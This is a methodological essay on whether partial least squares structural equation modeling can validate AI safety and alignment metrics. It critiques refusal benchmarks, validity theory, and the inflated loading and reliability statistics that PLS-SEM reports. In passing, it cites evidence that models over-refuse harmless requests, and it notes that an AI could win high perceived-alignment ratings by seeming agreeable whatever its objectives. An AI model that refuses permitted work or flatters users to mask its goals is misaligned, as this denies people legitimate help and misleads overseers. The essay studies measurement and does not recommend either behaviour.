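# Validating AI safety and alignment metrics with partial least squares structural equation models: statistical pitfalls and alternatives

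## What it means to validate a safety metric

Partial least squares structural equation modeling (PLS-SEM) is a statistical method for studying attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as trust or satisfaction. It combines test scores or questionnaire answers into weighted sums, one for each attribute, and then relates the sums to one another by regression. The method originated with the statistician Herman Wold and is widely used in survey research, including research on how people use AI tools. Some researchers have also applied it to questionnaires that language models fill in. The software also reports statistics that many users treat as proof that a measure is valid. Safety and alignment can't be observed directly either, so the method looks like a natural way to check the metrics that AI developers publish. Whether it can do so depends first on what validating those metrics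 involves.

Most of those metrics are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. Suppose a developer runs a language model on several benchmarks of harmful requests, finds that it refuses 95% of them on average, and announces that the model is safe. HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that averages five benchmarks into a single number, is easily read in much the same way. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited part of that suite and broke the inference into data, a claim and a warrant. The data are the prompts that a model passed and failed. The claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant is the assumption that one tendency to refuse produced the responses. Calling the model "safe" goes well beyond that claim. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026),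 in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers had defined in advance.

### The evidence behind a refusal score

A construct is the attribute that a metric is meant to measure. In the developer's case, it is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. An indicator is one observed score used to measure the construct, such as a benchmark score, the score on a single test item or a questionnaire answer. A case is one row of the data, here one AI model.

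Constructs can't be observed directly in a model, so researchers measure them through indicators, which depend on choices that have little to do with the model. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave the same responses to the automated judges of several benchmarks. For one set of prompts, the judge from the same benchmark marked 97% of responses unsafe, while a judge from another benchmark, with a stricter definition of "unsafe", marked about 12%.

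Reliability is the degree to which a score is free of random error. A reliable refusal rate should stay about the same when the developer samples fresh responses or draws new prompts of the same kind. Reliability is useful, but it doesn't show that the refusal rate measures what the developer intends, since a model that refuses every request, harmful or not, scores 100% every time.

Comparisons with other tests are more informative. Convergent validity means that measures of the same construct agree, so two refusal benchmarks should rank a set of models in similar order. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs can be told apart, so a refusal benchmark should agree less with a test of general knowledge than with another refusal benchmark. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons across 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*.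 They found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so the 95% refusal rate the developer announced may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

Agreement and disagreement between benchmarks can each have more than one explanation. Two benchmarks can agree because they share a scoring format, and Desai and colleagues found that using a language model as judge predicted similarity between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Benchmarks can also disagree because one of them is faulty, or because their makers meant different things by "refusal". Psychologists can often compare a new test with an older one that has already passed scrutiny, but few if any AI benchmarks are well enough established to be used this way.

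Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome outside the test. For a safety metric, the outcome that matters is harm in use, and Yu and colleagues object to the routine use of refusal rates as a substitute for measuring it. They propose estimating exposure by multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. They report that Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of prompts for hateful or toxic content. Both rates are high, but the estimated exposure is about six times higher for hateful or toxic content because people ask for it more often. This estimate does not establish how much injury the exposure causes.

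The term "predictive validity" is also used in a much weaker sense. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave language models a questionnaire about online shopping and analyzed the answers with PLS-SEM. Answers about the usefulness and ease of use of product recommendations predicted answers about the intention to buy, and they counted this as predictive validity. Both sets of answers came from the same questionnaire, so the prediction was not tested against any outside event.

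### Borsboom's stricter condition

Most of this evidence consists of correlations. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that validity depends on causation rather than correlation. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the reasoning at length. A test cannot measure an attribute that does not exist. If the attribute exists but does not affect the scores, the test measures something else or nothing. And if correlation were enough for measurement, every test would be valid, because everything correlates with everything else to some extent.

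On this account, a test is either valid or not. A noisy refusal test can be valid and a precise one invalid, because how well a test measures is a separate question from whether it measures the right attribute. Evidence for validity should therefore concern the process by which the attribute affects the scores. Stewart and colleagues apply this to refusal and consider it a strong candidate for a real attribute, since an identifiable training process produces it. Even so, refusal may not determine the score on some prompts. When a benchmark asks a model to reproduce a copyrighted text, the result depends mostly on whether the model memorized the text, and a model that never did can pass without refusing anything.

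Taken literally, the two conditions seem to allow too much. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size predicts benchmark results so strongly that common statistical estimates of a "capability" often act as proxies for size. Size exists, and differences in size cause differences in mathematics scores, so by the bare definition a mathematics benchmark would be a valid measure of the number of parameters. The sensible repair is to require researchers to specify how the attribute affects the score and to check that other causes do not explain the differences between cases. This stricter condition is probably what anyone who reads a refusal score as a refusal tendency already has in mind.

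The rival view, which psychologists associate with Samuel Messick, places validity in the interpretation of scores. Hood (2009) compares the two accounts in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*. For Messick, the question of validity can arise even when no real attribute corresponds to the construct. A regulator could therefore defend a refusal average as a useful screen for models that need closer inspection, without claiming that it measures a single attribute. But a metric is usually named for the attribute it is supposed to measure, and Borsboom's question is whether it measures that attribute.

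### Common factors and composites

Two equations express the difference between a cause of scores and a summary of them. A common factor is an unobserved variable that, by assumption, causes its indicators and so explains why they correlate. With every variable standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, the model for indicator number i is

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

where F is the factor, λᵢ is the loading (the strength of the link from factor to indicator) and eᵢ is error, which has no correlation with the factor or with the other errors. It follows that two indicators of the same factor correlate at λᵢ × λⱼ, the product of their loadings. Among cases with the same value of F, the indicators should not correlate at all. Data can contradict both statements.

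A composite runs the other way:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here the indicators come first, and the weights w define the composite. The composite need not cause anything, and its indicators need not correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which adds up scores for five signs of a newborn's condition. A doctor can use the total without believing that a single hidden quantity drives all five. Anyone can form a composite from any set of numbers, so its existence is not evidence of a construct.

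The developer's average refusal rate is a composite. The announcement treats it as a reading of a common factor.

PLS-SEM uses weights computed from the data to form composites, then runs regressions among them. Covariance-based SEM, the older alternative, fits common factors by choosing the loadings and factor correlations that bring the model's implied correlations as close as possible to the observed ones. Researchers often pick PLS-SEM for practical reasons. *Modeling Object Attention in Mobile AR for Intrinsic Cognitive Security* (2025), a study of attention in augmented reality, cites the method's few distributional assumptions and tolerance of small samples.

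Researchers then tend to go back to interpreting the composites as factors. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a PLS-SEM survey of software developers in small and medium-sized Italian firms, states a measurement model in which each construct causes the answers to its questions. This is the factor equation, but PLS-SEM calculates composites. The survey applies the usual thresholds, as does *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), which surveyed students about generative AI. These are 0.70 for composite reliability, an estimate of how free of random error a score is, and 0.50 for the average variance extracted, the mean of the squared loadings. Applying these thresholds does not compare the factor equation with the equation for a composite.

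### Models, runs and people as cases

A correlation describes differences between cases, so its meaning depends on what the cases are. Researchers validate AI metrics on data of three kinds.

In benchmark studies, each case is an AI model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared 13 models, Desai and colleagues 53, and Stewart and colleagues 81. These studies use rank correlations and item response models, which estimate the chance that a given AI model passes a given item. None of them uses PLS-SEM. A factor found in such data would explain why some AI models refuse more than others, but it need not be a mechanism inside any one of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make the same point about people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. They argue that a causal model of differences between people does not apply to the individual person.

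A researcher can also give one model the same questionnaire many times and treat each run as a case. Li and colleagues collected 500 runs each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, and compared the results with answers from 248 people. Changing the random seed or the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) produced too little variation for the statistical analysis. They therefore started each run with a random answer to a randomly chosen question, and the model answered the remaining questions based on the answers so far. As a result, some of the variation between runs comes from those randomly generated first answers. The questionnaire also came from research on people. In the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) warn that loadings estimated in one population may not hold in another, and that without comparable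 loadings a score loses its intended meaning.

PLS-SEM suits data in which each case is a person rating an AI system. *(AI peers) are people learning from the same standpoint* (2025) used it to relate learners' trust in AI characters to their willingness to learn with them. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, developed 13 questions on whether a system seems to understand its user's values and act on them. They tested the questionnaire with factor analysis rather than PLS-SEM, exploring its structure with 607 people and confirming it with another 259. They call the construct *perceived* value alignment because users cannot see a system's internal objectives. The distinction matters for safety because a system that is good at seeming agreeable could earn high ratings whatever its objectives.

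### Six tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true loadings for real models, so a wrong estimate can go unnoticed. In an invented example, the loadings can be set in advance. Suppose a large number of independent models are given three refusal tests, R1 to R3, and three honesty tests, H1 to H3. One factor causes the refusal scores and another causes the honesty scores, so Borsboom's two conditions hold by construction. Every true loading is 0.6, and the two factors correlate at 0.3, so models that refuse more harmful requests tend to be somewhat more honest.

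The factor accounts for 0.6² = 0.36 of each test's variance, and error accounts for the other 0.64. The tests are mediocre, since 0.36 is well below the 0.50 that PLS-SEM users ask for. Two tests of the same construct correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A refusal test and an honesty test correlate only because their factors do, at 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
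| R1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| R2 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| R3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| H1 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| H2 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| H3 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |

An analyst sees only this table, or a noisier version from a finite sample. Given the table, a method that recovers the constructs should return loadings of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.3 between refusal and honesty.

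## How partial least squares builds its scores

Wold developed partial least squares in the 1960s and 1970s, when computing time was scarce. It was faster than its rival LISREL, Jöreskog's program for covariance-based SEM, which uses maximum likelihood to find the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Rönkkö, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Marketing or methodology?*, quote Wold from 1982 calling his approach "easy and speedy on the computer" and admitting that its estimates of the relations between constructs are biased. LISREL's estimates are consistent, which means that they approach the true values as the number of cases grows. Wold (1983), in *Systems Analysis by Partial Least Squares*, wrote that maximum likelihood gives more accurate parameters while least squares gives more accurate predictions, and that a researcher generally can't have both.

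Computers have since made the difference in speed irrelevant, but partial least squares still estimates parameters less accurately. Someone who wants to validate a refusal metric needs to estimate parameters, such as the loadings and the factor correlation in the six-test example.

### The algorithm

The user first draws a path diagram that assigns each indicator to a construct and connects the constructs with arrows. *PLS path modeling* (Tenenhaus, Esposito Vinzi and colleagues, 2005) describes the steps that follow formally, and *Partial Least Squares Path Modeling* (Rönkkö, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) describes them in plain terms.

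1. The program standardizes the indicators and adds them up with unit weights, which gives one composite per construct.
2. It replaces each composite with a stand-in: the sum of the neighbouring composites, meaning those that an arrow joins to it. A neighbour that correlates negatively with the composite enters with a minus sign. The direction of the arrow makes no difference.
3. It computes new weights by comparing each construct's own indicators with the stand-in. In Mode A, an indicator's weight is its correlation with the stand-in. In Mode B, the program regresses the stand-in on all the construct's indicators at once and takes the regression coefficients as weights.
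4. It rebuilds the composites with the new weights, rescales them to variance 1, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.
5. It runs ordinary regressions among the final composites, one for each construct that has an arrow pointing at it.

If X holds the standardized indicators of one construct and z is the stand-in, the two modes are, up to scale,

Mode A: w = X′z

Mode B: w = (X′X)⁻¹X′z

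The extra term in Mode B accounts for overlap between the indicators. Mode A gives two nearly identical tests a high weight each, while Mode B divides the weight between them, often erratically when the tests correlate strongly. Tenenhaus and colleagues recommend Mode A where the construct is supposed to cause its indicators and Mode B where the indicators are supposed to make up the construct. Both modes produce composites, and step 5 is the same regression that a researcher could run on simple sum scores. Rönkkö and colleagues stress that only the weights distinguish the method from that simpler analysis.

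### The six tests by hand

In the six-test table, every refusal test correlates at 0.108 with every honesty test, so Mode A keeps the equal weights it started with. The sum of the three refusal tests and the sum of the three honesty tests each have variance 3 + 6 × 0.36 = 5.16. Their covariance is 9 × 0.108 = 0.972, so the composites correlate at 0.972 / 5.16 = 0.188.

The true correlation between the constructs is 0.3. The composites correlate less strongly because they contain the error in the tests. Sampling can't explain the shortfall, because the table describes an unlimited number of cases. Wold admitted this bias, which shrinks with more indicators but not with more cases. With thirty such tests per construct instead of three, the composites would correlate at 0.283.

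Now suppose the correlation between R1 and H1 is 0.208 instead of 0.108 and nothing else changes. The extra 0.1 could come from sampling error or from a prompt template that the two tests share. Either way, R1 is no better a test of refusal than before. With unit weights, the covariance between the sums rises to 1.072 and their correlation rises to 1.072 / 5.16 = 0.208, which matches the new correlation between R1 and H1 only by coincidence.

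Mode A uses the honesty sum, H1 + H2 + H3, as the stand-in for refusal. R1's covariance with this sum is 0.208 + 0.108 + 0.108 = 0.424. For R2 and R3, the covariance is 3 × 0.108 = 0.324 each. The new weights are therefore in the ratio 0.424 : 0.324 : 0.324, or 1.309 : 1 : 1. The honesty tests get the same weights because the table is symmetrical.

In the second round, the stand-in is 1.309 × H1 + H2 + H3. Its covariance with R1 is 1.309 × 0.208 + 0.216 = 0.488, and its covariance with R2 or R3 is 1.309 × 0.108 + 0.216 = 0.357. The gap between R1 and the other two grows because H1, the test R1 correlates with most, now has a larger weight.

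| Round | Covariance of R1 with stand-in | Covariance of R2 or R3 | Weights | Correlation between composites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.324 | 1.309 : 1 : 1 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.488 | 0.357 | 1.366 : 1 : 1 | 0.215 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.364 | 1.376 : 1 : 1 | 0.215 |

The weights settle where another round would leave the ratio r unchanged:

r = (0.208r + 0.216) / (0.108r + 0.216)

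The positive solution is r = 1.378. Each composite then has variance 1.378² + 2 + 0.72 × (2 × 1.378 + 1) = 6.60. The covariance between them is 0.108 × 3.378² + 0.1 × 1.378² = 1.42, which gives a correlation of 0.215.

The Mode A weights raise the correlation but make the composite a slightly worse measure of refusal. The refusal factor's share of the composite's variance falls from 62.8% with unit weights to 62.2% with Mode A weights, because the algorithm has moved weight towards one test for a reason unrelated to refusal. Mode B's weights settle near 3.29 : 1 : 1, which raises the correlation to 0.225 and lowers the factor's share to 55.1%. Ranking the three sets of weights by correlation would therefore reverse their order as measures of refusal.

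### Do the weights maximize R²?

An influential 2014 textbook on the method claimed that it maximizes R², the share of an outcome's variance that the regressions explain. Rönkkö and colleagues tested this claim on a survey of mobile phone customers that Tenenhaus and colleagues had used as their worked example. They predicted customers' loyalty to their provider from the provider's image, customers' satisfaction and customers' views of how it handles complaints. R² was 0.462 with Mode A and 0.499 with Mode B. Canonical correlation analysis, an older technique that chooses weights for two sets of variables so that the two weighted sums correlate as highly as possible, reached 0.514, so neither mode had maximized R².

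Several proponents of the method, some of whom wrote that textbook, replied in *Going beyond the untold facts in PLS–SEM and moving forward* (Hair, Sarstedt and colleagues, 2024). They object that canonical correlation analysis ignores the path diagram and treats all the predictors as a single block. That is true, but it doesn't make the claim correct. They also object that nearly all the canonical weights are negative, which would imply that being innovative gives a company a worse image. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the sign of a composite is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of the image, satisfaction and loyalty composites leaves R² unchanged, and only one negative weight remains, on whether customers trust what the company says and does.

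The two sides are closer on the main point than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hair and colleagues concede that some earlier descriptions, including their own, were inaccurate. They say the algorithm reduces the unexplained variance one piece at a time, using the current results for the other pieces. They cite Wold's statement that no overall criterion is strictly optimized, and regard this as a deliberate feature of the design. But then it is unclear what users mean when they call the weights "optimal". As *Fundamentals of path analysis in the social sciences* (2020) points out, nobody can say whether the weights are optimal without first stating the criterion.

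A maximal R² would be a doubtful reason to favor a safety metric in any case. The six tests showed that choosing weights to make a refusal score predict honesty scores as well as possible does not necessarily make it a better measure of refusal.

### Do they make scores more reliable?

The argument for higher reliability is more plausible. A good test of refusal should correlate more strongly with related constructs than a noisy one, so weights based on those correlations should favour the good tests. This works if the tests differ in quality and the constructs are related. In the six-test example, all the loadings are equal, so the first condition fails.

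The best evidence comes from *Common Beliefs and Reality About PLS* (Henseler, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2014), written by defenders of the method. It compares Mode A composites with sum scores on simulated data, with three indicators per construct and 500 samples per condition. The "true path" in the table is the strength of the relation between constructs set in the simulation.

| Constructs | True path | Cases | Loadings | Mode A | Sum score | Samples in which Mode A did better |
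|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 18.6% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.843 | 0.862 | 48.6% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.867 | 0.862 | 74.0% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 500 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.868 | 0.863 | 83.6% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.871 | 0.867 | 75.8% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.858 | 0.862 | 59.2% |

Mode A gains 0.6% when the true path is 0.5 and loses 16.8% when it is zero, because the weights then reflect chance correlations. These figures seem to be based on correlations between the score and the true factor, not on the squared correlations usually called reliabilities. Loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give a sum score a reliability of 0.745, whose square root is 0.863. On the squared scale, both the gain and the loss would be larger, but the loss would still be much larger than the gain.

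Henseler and colleagues consider the results in the same table a success for Mode A. They find the design of the first two rows, which copies that of earlier critics, unrepresentative because only one of 532 published models in three literature reviews had just two constructs, and the average was about eight. In the other four rows, which they find much more realistic, they say Mode A clearly outperforms sum scores. They recommend Mode A when the indicators differ in quality and the data hold enough information to estimate the weights, and they accept that equal weights do better when the indicators are equally good.

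Their point about realism is fair, but "clearly" is too strong. In the row with four constructs, Mode A does better in most samples but has the lower average, presumably because its shortfalls are larger than its gains. McIntosh, Edwards and Antonakis note in *Reflections on Partial Least Squares Path Modeling* that the average gains are only 0.004 to 0.005, and doubt that differences of this size matter in practice. They also find it inconsistent that Henseler and colleagues criticize their opponents for assuming that common factors underlie the data, when the reliabilities in Henseler and colleagues' own simulation presuppose one.

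A researcher with benchmark scores for a few dozen AI models would not know in advance which row of the table applied, because the study may be partly meant to find out whether refusal is related to honesty at all. Mode A would make the score half a percent more accurate if the two are related, but it may make the score much worse if they are not.

### One name, several scores

Because the stand-in in step 2 is built from a construct's neighbours, the weights depend on which arrows the user draws. Suppose a second researcher uses the same three refusal tests but relates refusal to general knowledge instead of honesty, and the correlations are the same as before except that the raised one now involves R3. Mode A then converges to weights of 1 : 1 : 1.378. Both researchers report a result about "refusal" from the same three columns of data, but the first researcher's score gives the most weight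 to R1 and the second's to R3.

The difference hardly matters in this mild case, since the two refusal scores correlate at 0.99. In Mode B they would correlate at 0.82. The differences can be much larger in real data. Rönkkö and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed a survey of manufacturers using one published path diagram and four rearrangements of it. The composites for trust in suppliers were all built from the same answers, but on average they correlated at 0.72 with one another and 0.83 with the simple sum score. One of them correlated with the others at only 0.24 to 0.43. Two composites also correlated more strongly, by 0.039 on average, when an arrow joined them in the diagram.

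In a later, more extreme demonstration, Rönkkö and colleagues took the satisfaction and loyalty questions from the mobile phone survey, added a third "construct" made from simulated dice rolls, and connected the three in different ways.

| | Die joined to loyalty | Die between satisfaction and loyalty | Die joined to satisfaction | Unit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of satisfaction question 1 | 0.370 | 1.165 | 0.437 | 0.400 |
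| Weight of satisfaction question 2 | 0.367 | −0.814 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| Weight of satisfaction question 3 | 0.462 | 0.015 | 0.446 | 0.400 |
| Correlation of satisfaction with loyalty | 0.650 | 0.022 | 0.659 | 0.580 |

In the first and third diagrams, an arrow also joins satisfaction and loyalty. In the second, they are connected only to the die, so the algorithm chooses their weights to fit random numbers. The correlation between satisfaction and loyalty falls from about 0.65 to nearly zero, even though the customers' answers are the same.

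Hair and colleagues answer that the algorithm requires every composite to have a neighbour it really correlates with, which the second diagram does not provide. They argue that theory should prevent anyone from drawing such a model. When satisfaction and loyalty are joined, the weights of the satisfaction questions are fairly stable. The demonstration therefore shows what the algorithm depends on, but it is a poor guide to how large the problem usually is. The survey of manufacturers shows that weights can shift substantially even when no dice are involved.

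Defenders can also argue that the weights are meant to depend on the diagram. For Henseler and colleagues, the weights should make a construct predict well within its network of relations, so a new network calls for new weights. That may suit a company that wants to forecast loyalty from one survey, but it suits a safety metric badly because people compare refusal scores across studies and years. If each analysis has its own weights, a score may change because the analyst drew the arrows differently, even if the AI models stayed the same. A developer could avoid this by publishing one set of weights and reusing it, but those weights would still depend on whichever diagram came first.

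### The composite equivalence index

The choice of weights often makes almost no difference. Rönkkö and colleagues propose checking this with the composite equivalence index, which is the correlation between a PLS composite and the unit-weighted sum of the same indicators. If the index is above 0.95, they recommend using the sum. If it is lower, they say the researcher should justify the unequal weights, or use equal ones if no theory supports them. They call the cutoff a conservative starting point that needs further research.

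For the six tests with the altered correlation, the index is 0.995 in Mode A, so under the proposal the researcher would replace the weights 1.378 : 1 : 1 with a plain sum. In Mode B it is 0.94, and the researcher would have to justify counting R1 more than three times as heavily as R2, which is impossible because all the tests have the same loading. In the mobile phone survey, the index rounds to 1.00 for every construct except loyalty, where it is 0.93. Loyalty is lower because one of its three questions, about how large a price difference would make the customer switch provider, has little in common with the other two. Without that question, the index for loyalty rises to 0.99.

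Hair, Sharma and colleagues (2024) reject the proposal in *The shortcomings of equal weights estimation and the composite equivalence index*. They used SmartPLS, a commercial program for the method, and one of them declares a financial interest in it, but their objections still deserve an answer.

One argument against sum scores is that they hide bad indicators. In the mobile phone survey, Mode A gives the odd loyalty question a weight of 0.13, against 0.45 and 0.66 for the other two, so the question does little harm. The estimated effect of satisfaction on loyalty is 0.485 with the question and 0.489 without it. Equal weights give 0.406 with the question and 0.464 without it. Mode A therefore helps researchers who never inspect their indicators. A researcher who runs a factor analysis first, as Rönkkö and colleagues advise, would find the question's loading of 0.10 and drop it.

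Hair and colleagues also show that nearly identical scores can give different regression results. In a study of corporate reputation, the index was above 0.95 for all the constructs involved, but the estimated effect of a company's perceived quality on its perceived competence was 0.430 with PLS weights and 0.338 with equal weights. When predictors overlap, small changes in their scores can shift the estimated effect from one predictor to another. The index can't detect this because it compares scores one construct at a time. The difference between the two estimates also doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

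Their remaining evidence is about prediction, where Wold claimed least squares was accurate. They simulated samples of 500 cases in which some indicators were better than others and tested the predictions on new data. When the indicators differed only slightly in quality, PLS weights predicted better in 83% to 100% of the samples, although the index was always above 0.95. Equal weights predicted better in most samples only when the indicators were equally good. The margin can be tiny, which these percentages don't show. On two real surveys, the average squared prediction error was 0.629 with PLS weights against 0.630 with equal weights, and 0.555 against 0.559. Only the second difference was statistically significant, and it was less than 1% of the error.

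## Why the reported loadings are too high

When the weights in PLS-SEM are nearly equal, the scores hardly differ from plain sums of the indicators. Even then, the loadings, average variance extracted (AVE) and composite reliability that the software reports are too high if a common factor causes the indicators, and collecting more cases does not remove the bias.

Proponents of PLS-SEM accept that it overestimates factor loadings and underestimates the paths between constructs. Cheah, Sarstedt and colleagues (2026), three of whom also wrote a leading textbook on the method, say so in *Consistent Partial Least Squares Structural Equation Modeling Using SmartPLS*. Proponents and critics disagree about how much the error matters.

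### Where the excess comes from

PLS-SEM users use "loading" to mean the correlation between an indicator and the composite that contains it, rather than a link from a factor to the indicator. Rönkkö and colleagues noted in 2016 that users inspect these correlations instead of running a factor analysis. The correlations are inflated because part of each one is the indicator's correlation with itself.

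Suppose that k standardized indicators all correlate with one another at r, and that a researcher adds them up with equal weights. The covariance of any one indicator with the sum is 1 (for the indicator itself) plus r for each of the other k − 1 indicators. The variance of the sum is k times this covariance. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives

reported loading = √[(1 + (k − 1)r) / k]

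The loadings are all equal here, so AVE is the square of any one of them:

reported AVE = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Under the common factor model, two equally good indicators correlate at λ × λ, so the true squared loading is r, and so is the true AVE. The excess is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k − r = (1 − r) / k

Error makes up a share 1 − r of each indicator's variance, and the reported AVE includes 1/k of that error as if it were variance explained by the construct. This excess shrinks as indicators are added, but it does not depend on the number of cases.

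Composite reliability uses the same loadings:

composite reliability = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)]

In the six-test example, k is 3 and r is 0.36, so the excess in AVE is 0.64 / 3 = 0.21.

| | True value | PLS-SEM output | Usual pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| AVE | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Composite reliability | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The refusal tests pass on every line, though they should fail. Removing a test from its own sum doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining sum contains the error in the other two tests. This makes R1's correlation with the sum of R2 and R3 too low, at 0.44.

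Even three columns of unrelated random numbers, added with equal weights, have loadings of 0.58, an AVE of 0.33 and a composite reliability of 0.60, although the true value of all three statistics is zero.

### How weak the indicators can be

The formula also gives the weakest indicators that still pass. The table assumes equal correlations, equal weights and unlimited data.

| Indicators | Correlation needed for AVE of 0.50 | True loading at that point | Correlation needed for composite reliability of 0.70 | True reliability at that point |
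|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

With correct loadings, an AVE of 0.50 would always require a correlation of 0.50 and a loading of 0.71.

With two equally weighted indicators, the reported AVE is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation between them, so it reaches 0.50 whenever r is not negative. It also reaches 0.50 with unequal weights, as long as both are positive. A developer who combined two unrelated benchmarks into a "safety" construct would therefore meet the usual standard for convergent validity.

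*Why researchers should be cautious about using PLS-SEM* (Henseler, Schuberth and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 guide to the method that concedes this point about pairs of indicators. In the paper's invented study of buyers' trust in a supplier, two survey questions had true loadings of 0.70 and 0.80. Their composite reliability should have been 0.72, but PLS-SEM reported 0.87.

Meeting the thresholds for both AVE and composite reliability is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both are calculated from the same loadings. With three or more equal loadings, an AVE of 0.50 guarantees a composite reliability of at least 0.75.

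### The Fornell-Larcker rule

AVE is also used in a common check of discriminant validity, which Claes Fornell and David Larcker proposed in 1981. Each construct's AVE must be larger than its squared correlation with every other construct, because a construct should share more variance with its own indicators than with another construct.

The rule was meant for factor analysis. PLS-SEM makes it easier to pass, because the reported AVE is too high and the correlation between composites is too low. In the six-test example, the rule should compare an AVE of 0.36 with a squared correlation of 0.3² = 0.09, but PLS-SEM compares 0.57 with 0.188² = 0.04. Both comparisons give the right verdict here, because refusal and honesty are different constructs.

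Now suppose refusal and honesty are the same attribute under two names, so that all six tests correlate at 0.36. The two sums then have a covariance of 9 × 0.36 = 3.24 and a correlation of 3.24 / 5.16 = 0.63. The squared correlation is 0.39, well below the reported AVE of 0.57, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that they are distinct.

Better tests would not help. If every pair of the six tests correlates at r, the reported AVE exceeds the squared correlation by

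(1 − r)²(1 + 8r) / [3(1 + 2r)²]

which is never negative when r is between 0 and 1. With three equally good tests on each side, the rule can't detect that two constructs are identical, even with unlimited data. With four tests on each side, it can do so only if the tests correlate at more than 0.45. If the researcher used the true AVE and the true correlation between the factors, the comparison would be between r and 1, and the rule would detect the duplication every time the tests contained any error.

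### Constructs assembled at random

Rönkkö and colleagues tested all three criteria on real data from a corporate reputation survey in a PLS-SEM textbook. The survey had three questions each on how competent a company seems, how likeable it seems and how loyal its customers are, and one question on satisfaction.

They ran the textbook's model and then two they knew to be wrong. In one, they assigned some questions to the wrong constructs. In the other, they merged competence and likeability into one construct with six questions. Finally, they assigned the questions to constructs at random, ten times.

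| Model | Lowest composite reliability | Lowest AVE | Fornell-Larcker rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook model | 0.864 | 0.680 | Pass |
| Questions in the wrong constructs | 0.793 | 0.562 | Pass |
| Competence and likeability merged | 0.892 | 0.581 | Pass |
| Ten random assignments | 0.785 | 0.550 | Six of ten fail |

All thirteen models passed the AVE and composite reliability checks. The textbook model and the merged model can't both be right, because the first treats competence and likeability as different constructs and the second treats them as the same one.

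The formula explains why random groups do so well. With three questions, an AVE of 0.550 requires an average correlation of only about 0.33. Questions about the same company easily correlate that strongly, because customers who like a company tend to rate it well on everything. Benchmark scores could too, since Kearns found that model size affects many of them at once.

Running the formula backwards roughly removes the excess from the published figures. The correction isn't exact because real questions don't all correlate equally. In the textbook model, the lowest AVE falls from 0.68 to 0.52, so every construct still passes the 0.50 threshold. The lowest AVE falls to 0.34 in the model with misplaced questions and to between 0.33 and 0.41 in the random ones. The merged construct only just fails, at 0.497. With this correction, the threshold therefore separates the textbook model from all twelve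 wrong ones. Rönkkö and colleagues also recommend factor analysis as a better source of loadings for these statistics.

### The defence of the criteria

In the main reply, *PLS-SEM and reflective constructs*, Guenther, Guenther and colleagues (2025) object that the demonstration relied on selected statistics and outdated guidelines, and say that the full range of current criteria detects practically all of the wrong models. Those criteria include Cronbach's alpha (an older estimate of reliability) and the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (which compares correlations between and within constructs). Neither uses PLS-SEM loadings or weights. If these are the criteria that detect the wrong models, a researcher could apply them without running PLS-SEM.

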